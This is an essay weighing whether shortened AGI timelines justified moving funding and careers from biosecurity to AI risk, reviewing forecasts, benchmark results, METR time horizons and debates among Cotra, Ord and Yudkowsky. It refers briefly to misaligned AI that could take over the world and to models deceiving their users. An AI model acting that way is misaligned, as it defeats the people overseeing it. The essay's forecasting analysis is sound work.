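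There is also good evidence that early dates for transformative AI influenced the grants long before the published forecasts fell. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that it had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes him as saying that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority than he was planning to make it. This is useful evidence because he wrote it at the time and considered what he would have done with a different forecast, which people rarely do. In November 2021 he gave the same minimum, 10 percent by 2036, so a change in that figure probably doesn't explain any growth in AI grants in between.

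Karnofsky was reconsidering more than AI timelines in those early years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he lists three related subjects on which his views had changed dramatically: AI risk, the potential of the people and ideas in effective altruism, and how much to rely on measurable results and feedback when judging a cause. Someone who no longer requires such feedback will find work on AI more attractive whether AGI is ten or fifty years away.

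The participant who quoted the 2016 statement thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than its reputation suggested. People associated it with a median forecast of about thirty years and a 10 percent risk, but many of its staff believed earlier, riskier scenarios were easier to influence and chose grants accordingly. Karnofsky recalls spending a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 on what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He thought a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action and that a more precise forecast wasn't worth much extra effort.

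A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley institute that Open Philanthropy funded, likewise thought that the funder's AI timelines had made little difference to its technical grants. The researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question but got no answer, because the funder didn't want grantees to adopt its opinions. If all this is right, shorter timelines affected the technical grants less than the published forecasts imply. They could make the funder spend more, but much of the work would be the same.

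Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thinks a funder that mostly expects AGI to be distant and survivable ends up paying for papers that do more harm than good, even if it says it wants to prepare for an earlier date. In his view, only ChatGPT ended the deadlock. If he is right, expecting AGI sooner could have changed the grants a great deal. The funder's defenders may misremember, but the 2016 statement doesn't depend on their memory. However, it shows only what Karnofsky intended, not which grants he would have turned down if he had expected AGI much later.

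### People whose dates hardly moved

A nearer date can't explain why someone's priorities changed if they expected AGI in the early 2030s all along, as several influential longtermists seem to have done. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, MacAskill recalls that Ord's median estimate for AGI in 2017 was fifteen years away, or about 2032. Ord still had the results of an exercise from that year, in which he asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was also Ord's own median.

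In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI was June 2033. Someone who expected AGI in 2034 when Ord ran his exercise, and who adopted the Metaculus forecast eight years later, would have moved their date about a year earlier. Six of the eight people in the exercise also gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035. Even after her revision, Cotra gave only a 35 percent chance of TAI by 2036, though TAI and AGI don't mean quite the same thing.

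Eight people are a small sample, and the exercise left out Bostrom, the institute's founder. The institute also had more influence over which risks longtermists thought about than over where the money went. But MacAskill remembers early dates being common around Open Philanthropy too. In what he calls the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", a couple of leading AI safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which had mastered Go, had already alarmed people. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI within ten to twenty years. MacAskill disagreed, and he now thinks he was wrong.

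In 2017 Ord gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2034. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI, which he based on an even chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within the century. He may have become more cautious in between, or have expected a long delay between AGI and AI more intelligent than humanity. He may also have moved his public figure closer to expert opinion, which he cited in support of it. If he had put the chance of such AI within the century at 90 percent and kept his 20 percent risk of losing control, his total would have been 18 percent. His published estimate may therefore have understated the danger his private dates implied.

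Some people deliberately kept their AI timelines private. A participant in the same discussion recalls a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so in public, because they feared this would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. When such people later publish short timelines, they appear to have changed their minds. Longtermists' private sense of urgency may therefore have grown less than the published forecasts suggest.

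### Why individuals changed their minds

Personal accounts can at least show whether people considered AI timelines when making a decision. Julia Wise, who did general work for the effective altruism community, gives a candid account in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (Wise 2022), though she came to AI from global health rather than from biosecurity. When she first read about AI risk in 2011, she disliked the idea of spending money on it. She didn't want it to compete with global health. Her only option seemed to be donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and she didn't understand how its work would help. The people who worried about AI also seemed to be Californian "tech guys", with whom she had little in common.

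In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's became especially worried about short AI timelines after talking to people she knew in the field. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, and Wise felt she was part of the same group as her in a way the Californians were not. Wise began to take the danger seriously. By then there was also more work on AI policy, which Wise found easier to understand. She also mentions that once she had children, she felt strongly that they should have long and healthy lives.

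The date influenced Wise only because it alarmed a friend, and she might have reacted in much the same way if the friend had been alarmed by how hard AI is to control. When a reader pointed out that she seemed to have responded more to a friend's emotional appeal than to the arguments, she agreed. After changing her mind, she kept donating to global health and community-building because much of the obvious work on AI already had funding, but she started encouraging other people to consider careers in preventing global catastrophes.

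Erin Braid replied that she had also resented the prominence of AI in effective altruism and then stopped. She mentions that the work had become more concrete, that she had more practice with longtermist thinking, and that she no longer believed AI was what put outsiders off the movement, but she doesn't mention how soon advanced AI might arrive.

Someone who finds AI more urgent may still recommend work on biosecurity. In October 2025, Cotra suggested in *Ajeya's Quick takes* that a number of generalists, people who are good at operations, research and getting things done, should probably switch from AI to biosecurity. She put the existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30 percent and the risk from biological threats at about 1 to 3 percent, but she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem. The biological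 figures came largely from a colleague whose timelines were about as short as hers, and they took those timelines into account.

Cotra's advice is strong evidence that shorter timelines don't automatically lead people to move from biosecurity to AI. She had publicly shortened her median AI timeline by ten years and thought AI was roughly ten times as dangerous as biological risks, but she still concluded that the next generalist could do more good outside AI. She wasn't advising technical AI researchers to leave, and she admitted that biosecurity was not her field.

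### Telling urgency apart from other causes

Several other changes could also have moved money and people toward AI:

- The collapse of FTX made money scarcer, which gave funders a reason to protect the causes they already ranked highest.
- Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, so policy work could achieve more whether AGI was near or not.
- People in biosecurity avoid discussing some threats in public, in case they give attackers ideas, and this makes it harder for outsiders to see what work needs doing.
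- COVID-19 brought new money and attention to pandemics, which may have made biosecurity look less neglected at first and less pressing once the interest faded.
- People take on the beliefs of those around them, as Cotra admitted when she wrote that AI agents were still useless to her but that she was largely deferring to "the consensus in my local social circle" that this didn't matter much.

Timing can't separate most of these causes, because ChatGPT, the collapse of FTX and the new interest from governments all came within about a year. People's responses when forecasts moved later are more informative. The Metaculus median for general AI went from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025, and 80,000 Hours afterwards pushed its own estimate out by a few years. If urgency explained every decision, some people should have slowed down a little. Instead, Coefficient Giving doubled its AI spending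 in 2025 and expected to more than double it again in 2026, and 80,000 Hours kept its strategy. This is only mild evidence against urgency, though, since 2033 is still soon and organizations can't change their plans every few months.

The kind of work people choose should be better evidence. A nearer date favours projects that produce results quickly, in every field including AI. A higher conditional risk or a larger budget would also favour AI, but wouldn't by itself favour quick projects over slow ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports one sign of a preference for quick projects, which is that AI safety researchers whose timelines are shrinking dislike how long it takes to write papers. But it also says that the field moves too fast for peer review to keep up, which would discourage people from publishing in journals even if they expected AGI in 2060.

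The growth of training programmes such as MATS is also ambiguous evidence of urgency. Someone who expects AGI within three years should be reluctant to spend much on them, but a short fellowship still makes sense for someone who expects it in 2033, and probably more than a doctorate does. Breaking grants down by how soon the funder expected results would be more helpful than the usual breakdown by cause.

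People's stated reasons are the most direct evidence, but they can mislead. For example, Cotra planned to stress urgency when recruiting. Recruits who heard a lot about short timelines would naturally cite them when asked why they had joined, even if a friend's influence or a well-paid job had mattered more. Reasons recorded before a decision are more reliable, especially if the person also says what they would do under a different forecast, as Karnofsky did in 2016.

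The curves that Ord collected in 2017 would allow a similar comparison. One of his colleagues expected AGI in 2024 and another in 2079, although both worked at the same institute and had heard many of the same arguments. If urgency strongly affects what people choose to do, the first should have turned to AI sooner than the second and chosen work that would produce results within a few years.

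## Was the shortening of timelines justified, and was it late?

Between 2020 and 2022, most people who made checkable forecasts about AI underestimated how fast it would progress, especially in mathematics. That gave them good reason to expect AGI sooner, but it didn't show how much sooner, because people who forecast AI equally well over a year or two can disagree completely about the next twenty. Whether they were late to shorten their timelines depends on what each of them already believed. Someone who had expected models to keep improving as they got larger learned much less from ChatGPT than someone who hadn't.

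### Billion-dollar training runs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a defender of Open Philanthropy compared two forecasts of the cost of the most expensive training run. Cotra's 2020 report predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* confirms both figures. Cotra also expected spending to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 8.4 years.

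The superforecasters' $35 million was already too low in 2023, a year before their deadline. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to track the record training cost, which was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026. Compared with the Grok 4 estimate, Cotra's figure was about two times too high and the superforecasters' was 14 times too low, although Grok 4 came out some months after the period the superforecasters were asked about.

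These estimates leave out a lot of spending. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 computing costs, Epoch AI counted only the final run of each released model as training and put preparatory experiments in a different category. Cotra also thought the most expensive run would probably be for an unreleased model. If so, a developer may have spent $1 billion on a run in 2025 without outsiders knowing.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but she also lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion training run by 2025. Her timeline therefore shortened for reasons other than an expectation that companies would spend more.

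A funder who trusted the superforecasters instead of Cotra would have expected a much later date than her 2050, which some people think was itself far too late. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on spending, computer prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Asked directly, they gave only a 3.75 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year up to 2070. They did better than Cotra on algorithmic progress, where she made her largest error. Their answers imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every 1.6 years, which is faster than she assumed, although they were forecasting only image recognition.

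### From 7 to 50 percent in one day

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for some of the most informative forecasts of the period. In August 2021 his research group set up a contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question, in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of competition problems his group had compiled, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

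Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first predictions with the results as of 30 June 2022. The forecasters had expected scores of 12.7 percent on MATH and 57 percent on MMLU, but the best systems scored 50.3 and 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress in recognizing actions in videos was somewhat faster than predicted. Progress was slower than predicted only on the fourth benchmark, recognizing images altered to fool the system.

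Google published the 50.3 percent result on MATH, from its model Minerva, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7 percent, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps like this, a single large miss is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it seems.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because others also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only a one in four chance that it would exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the contest forecasters expected over 50 percent by 2025, and he thought most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less progress than he did.

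Some forecasters corrected themselves quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered predictions for the following summer, which he checked in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did, but the contest forecasters' MMLU predictions were far too low for a second time.

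The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. In their first round, they gave a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. They raised their forecasts after hearing about Minerva, but not by enough. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probabilities that each group's final forecasts assigned to what happened.

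| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Even people known for expecting fast progress had thought this unlikely. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had put the chance at 8 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it at 16 percent.

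### Better forecasts of benchmarks than of consequences

Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI and overestimated others. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament that it had commissioned. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Most of the questions closed before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Some had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

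By 2025, forecasts of AI benchmark results had become fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
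|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
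| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were much further off on revenue and public opinion than on most of the benchmarks. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated baseline. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only about $19 billion. Revenue far exceeded the forecasts, whereas economic effects in the earlier tournament had tended to fall short of them.

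The survey respondents who expected full human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show that people with short timelines understand AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament, where accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

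One reason is that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. The olympiad result might therefore change his timeline very little. The failed forecasts of 2021 and 2022 should have shortened the timelines of people who expected AGI late *because* they expected slow progress on such tests, but those failures are much weaker evidence against Erdil's view.

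### Should they have seen it coming?

Carlsmith's 2023 essay on changes of mind about AI risk contains an argument that also applies to dates. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their probability today is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose they give a chance of *q* that a system as good as ChatGPT will appear by the end of 2022. Then:

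probability of early AGI today = *q* × (probability if the system appears) + (1 − *q*) × (probability if it doesn't)

Somebody who was sure in 2020 that such a chatbot was coming, and who knew that it would alarm them, should have been alarmed in 2020. More generally, the last term can't be negative, so the appearance of the system can multiply their probability by at most 1/*q*. Take a person who starts with a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, as Cotra did in 2020:

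| Chance they gave the system beforehand | Largest justified increase | Highest new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | 75% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 30% |
| 80% | 1.25-fold | 19% |

The same chatbot could therefore justify a large revision by someone who had expected language models to stall, but almost none by someone who had expected them to improve. Cotra was close to the second case. She had given an 80 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would eventually produce transformative AI, which implies at least an 80 percent chance that they would keep improving for two more years. Seeing that improvement could by itself have raised her estimate from 15 percent to no more than about 19 percent. She raised it to 35 percent, which fits her own account that she had mostly rethought her forecasting model.

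Carlsmith's argument is easy to overstate. A consistent person can think they will *likely* revise in a particular direction, as long as a small chance of a larger revision the other way balances it. For example, someone who puts the chance of advanced AI by a given date at 30 percent might see an 80 percent chance of rising to 35 percent and a 20 percent chance of dropping to 10 percent. Four in five such people would end up with shorter timelines without having made a mistake. So a forecaster who shortened their timelines in 2022 wasn't necessarily biased in 2020.

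The rule also doesn't cover a person who thinks of a new argument rather than sees new evidence. But if they know that people who study the question for longer tend to arrive at earlier dates, they should shift their estimate part of the way toward those dates before studying it themselves.

Some of what happened after November 2022 was new information even to people who believed in scaling. ChatGPT's popularity attracted investment and showed that language models could become widely used products, which Cotra had found were still missing in August 2022. A few people, though, already knew about GPT-4 before its release. One tournament participant recalls, in the comments on Steinhardt's second review, that he didn't forecast on the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

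GPT-3 should have been bigger news in 2020, because it showed that general abilities improve with scale. Yet machine-learning researchers moved their forecast thirteen years earlier only between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. If the change was justified, it was probably at least a year late, because much of the evidence was already available at the time of the earlier survey, including GPT-3 and, by the end of June, Minerva. This criticism applies less to the Metaculus forecasters, who reacted to the new models of early 2022 before ChatGPT made such models famous, although their forecasts had drifted to later dates during 2021.

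People also respond to how vivid an event is, a habit that Carlsmith's argument is meant to correct. A reader of Steinhardt's first review wrote that it had made them more worried about AI than anything else posted on LessWrong that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". The reader had watched several careful forecasters call something very unlikely before it happened.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

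In December 2025 Yudkowsky gave a harsher verdict. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had been badly wrong about both when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, that these views had determined who got money, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. His main examples were Cotra's median date of 2050 and Carlsmith's risk estimate of 5 percent. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone with a shorter timeline or a higher risk estimate had been able to direct substantial funds or use Open Philanthropy's reputation.

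He was unimpressed that Open Philanthropy had conceded a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared the organization to an expert in an expensive suit who stands up on a sinking ship, while others are calling for the lifeboats, and announces a 10 percent chance of sinking within a week. Another participant replied that the comparison would be fair only if the expert had also been one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

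Other replies disputed the history. Ord's 2017 exercise, which had a median of 2034, counters much of the accusation against Oxford. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model of AI-accelerated research recalled that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was almost final well before ChatGPT came out, so its publication in early 2023 wasn't a hasty response. But the report's median was still 2043, so it wasn't the kind of dissent Yudkowsky was asking about.

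The defenders' best evidence is that others did much worse. Cotra's forecast of training costs was far closer than the superforecasters', and one participant said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. The same participant argued that if the superforecasters had been leaning toward Open Philanthropy's views, they would have predicted faster progress, because its staff expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Yudkowsky answered that forecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement the funder would welcome. He pointed to a contest for essays that might change the funder's mind, which he said had rewarded only arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

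A forecast can be less wrong than the superforecasters' and still not be good enough to guide hundreds of millions of dollars in spending. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten's assessment, explains why a chain of estimates can fail. If you multiply five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of four or five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships because people roughly understand each step. It fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, which the essay says is the case for the computation required for AGI. It notes that Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework with his own estimate of that requirement and got much earlier dates.

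Yudkowsky's alternative was to say "I don't know" and to add, if pressed, that Cotra's dates were too late. This would have avoided false precision, but a funder still has to choose between five-year and twenty-year grants, and "I don't know" doesn't settle that. One of Cotra's defenders asked what a better method would have been. Still, people tend to rely on a number once they have one, even if it comes with many caveats.

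In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that AGI would not come just from scaling up ChatGPT and might take surprisingly long, but that children conceived then might have only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. A critic read this as a median forecast of about late 2028 and thought it could easily prove as wrong as Cotra's.

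The critic also had other very short forecasts in mind. Anthropic had publicly predicted AI equal to "a country of geniuses" by early 2027, and both the essay series *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027* had AGI arriving in 2027. If these dates pass without AGI, the critic argued, Cotra deserves some credit for having pushed toward later dates. Yudkowsky didn't defend the forecasts, and he thought choosing the title *AI 2027* meant giving up future credibility for attention. A member of the team behind it replied that 2027 had been roughly the single most likely year and never a confident prediction.

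Yudkowsky said Cotra's median forecast for AGI was too late, and nearly everyone who now forecasts AGI, including Cotra, agrees. His claim that a 5 percent estimate of the danger was too low can't be tested in a comparable way against the record of benchmarks or training costs.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecasters who had learned from 2022 to expect surprises in one direction were soon surprised in both. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One, o3, appeared while people were still filling in the survey for 2025. It raised the record on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to almost 72 percent. By February 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved to April 2030.

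In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered two estimates made at the start of the year. The chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from 25 to 15 percent, and the chance by the start of 2033 fell from 50 to 45 percent.

The main evidence was METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The author had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about three and a half. The horizon had still grown faster that year, doubling every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, but much of the gain could have been a single jump with o3.

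Although progress had sped up, the author was right to expect AGI later, for the reason Carlsmith gives. To use invented figures, suppose the author had seen a 25 percent chance of spectacular progress in 2025, which would have raised the probability for 2029 to 55 percent. For the two possible outcomes to average out to the starting estimate of 25 percent, merely good progress had to lower it to 15 percent. Anyone who would have shortened their timeline after a breakthrough has to lengthen it a little when the breakthrough doesn't come.

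One reader wondered whether this put too much weight on one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. But Metaculus forecasters moved in the same direction, and by October their forecast date for the arrival of general AI was June 2033.

METR's next measurements showed faster progress than the Redwood author had expected. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that models' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Redwood author's expected doubling every 170 days would have given only about nine hours by the time METR tested that model. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead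 of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

A faster trend brings the dates forward noticeably, but not enormously. Assuming one doubling every 170 days, Redwood Research put AI that reliably completes month-long tasks four years away, in mid-2029. One doubling every four months would shorten the wait to a little under three years, or mid-2028. By October 2026, the Metaculus date for general AI had returned to November 2030, close to where it had been in early 2025. People who changed their plans with each of these movements would have ended up with roughly the plans they started with.

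METR's measurements are also unreliable for the best recent models, because METR does not trust values above 16 hours with its current tasks. A model that succeeds half the time may still be of little use for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and METR's tasks tend to have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research projects. The Redwood author guessed that even after AI could reliably do month-long benchmark tasks, it might take another two years to automate research engineering. Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap, and thought it about three times as likely that the trend would speed up sharply before then.

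Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, doubted that the trend had carried over to real work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. If he is right, longer horizons on tests don't yet mean that AI is speeding up its own development, as most of the shortest timelines require. But his criticism doesn't show that the 2020 forecasts were right, because AI could improve at a steady rate from here without this feedback and still reach AGI well before 2050.

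### How much would an arrival prove?

Nobody can score a median date for AGI until people agree that AGI has arrived, and even then one event would be limited evidence. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15 percent in 2020 and 35 percent in 2022. If it arrives by then, the result will favour the newer forecast by 35 to 15, about 2.3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the older one by 85 to 65, only 1.3 to 1. Neither result would prove that she was right or wrong to revise her forecast.

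Debate hasn't settled the matter either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months of the 2022 tournament discussing their disagreements, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side changed the other's mind much.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the AI experts at 9 percent. The experts will look far better if he does, but the result will hardly distinguish the two groups if he doesn't, because both expected that.

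People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how much it will change the world, and therefore about whether and why to reorganize their priorities around it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some people expect AGI in 2030 but think the world of 2050 will differ from today's only about as much as 2025 did from 2000. She thought there was a good chance that it would differ as much as today's world does from that of hunter-gatherers.

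## Did shorter timelines justify favouring AI over other risks?

Suppose that forecasters were right to expect AGI sooner. A funder who had divided money sensibly between AI and biosecurity under the old dates still needs an argument for moving some of it:

1. The nearer date makes one more dollar or year of work on AI more valuable.
2. It adds more to the value of that work than to the value of work on the next-best cause.
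3. The money and people that move can do useful work on AI before it arrives.
4. Therefore, some money and people should move to AI.

Shorter timelines justify favouring AI over other risks only if three premises hold. First, today's work must do more against early AI than against late AI. Second, shorter timelines must raise the value of AI work more than the value of work on other risks. Pandemic work could gain just as much, for example if the same AI systems help people design pathogens. Third, people must be able to move into AI work in time to help, which a biologist who needs three years to retrain can't do if AGI arrives in two.

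Whether a funder should move money to AI risk also depends on how much it was already giving. A funder that was giving too little under the old timelines should give more even if timelines never change, while one that was giving too much may be right not to add more after they shorten. The argument for shifting money doesn't require AGI to be certain to arrive soon or work on other risks to become pointless, though people often rely on one of these stronger claims.

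### Hedging against an early date or betting on it

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence for a narrow forecast, and that anyone who holds one must think it very unlikely that well-informed people who disagree have better judgment on the question. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. In 2017 he had given AGI an even chance by 2034. His date therefore moved slightly later while most published dates moved much earlier, though his newer forecast is probably for a more demanding level of AI.

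Ord distinguishes hedging against AI arriving early from betting that it will. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. Betting means planning as if an early date were correct. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more than they do. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

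People who bet on short timelines may do work that suits only the conditions of the next few years. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, there will have been two more American presidential elections. Different companies may lead the industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. American export controls, which deny China advanced chips, may have pushed it to build a strong chip industry of its own. The technology may also have changed, as there were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote. He therefore advises against compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs a company or a government, and against public claims that will look foolish if AI takes longer.

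The other drawback is that people neglect work that takes five years or more to produce benefits. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organization, writing a book, doing a PhD, training students, and rising through a government department. He once thought it was too late to write another book after *The Precipice*. A book needs about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so another book would keep about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

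Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20 to 50 percent of its value in this way, which is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He thought people shy away from such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but the prospect of regret doesn't show that starting the project was a mistake.

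One reader of Ord's essay made a good case for concentrating on early arrival of AI anyway. This reader put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous, and easier to plan for because the world would still resemble today's. The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thought work aimed at late arrival would usually be less useful if AI comes early.

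If that last claim is true, people who plan for early dates lose little if AI arrives later. That seems right for much technical research, such as methods for testing whether a model is deceiving its users. It is less convincing for a policy campaign built around the current government, or for a young researcher who skips a doctorate and later needs it. The reader also conceded that work on making the future better, as opposed to preventing a takeover, might achieve more if there is more time.

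Ord and this reader disagree less about slow projects than one would expect from their forecasts. On Ord's forecast, AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving before a slow project pays off, so the project must be 1.25 times as good as one that pays off immediately to be worth choosing. On the reader's forecast, the chance is 50 percent, so the project must be twice as good. Ord adds that few people work on AI safety today, which makes immediate work more valuable. If that doubles its value (an invented figure), the slow project must be 2.5 times as good on Ord's forecast and 4 times as good on the reader's. Ord thinks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, and guesses that a project taking five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time.

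Another reader doubted that the AI safety community was hedging well at all. If AI arrives in three years, alignment research may not be finished, and work to delay AI would be a better hedge. Spending a lot on AI safety therefore does not necessarily prepare for AI arriving early.

Ord mostly compares projects within AI, but his forecast is also relevant to the choice between AI and pandemics. Biosecurity work could matter for less time if AGI arrives early, but on his forecast there is an even chance that it will matter for at least another twelve years.

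### Does advanced AI make other work pointless?

Some people don't compare causes because they think AI will make work on everything else useless. In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author examined three versions of this argument in a project for the research organization Rethink Priorities.

The optimistic version is that AI with good aims will soon solve the other problems for us. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that many problems need more than intelligence. Scientists have developed excellent treatments for HIV, but by one estimate, US political decisions to stop delivering them will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI may also help both sides of a conflict, since it can speed up the search for new drugs but also help someone design a biological weapon. And if we should leave other problems to a future AI, it isn't clear why AI safety should be an exception.

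Shorter timelines give some support to prioritising AI over pandemics, because there would be fewer years to get through before advanced AI could help prevent them. But an engineered pandemic could happen before then, and people could use early AI systems to cause one before anyone has built better defences.

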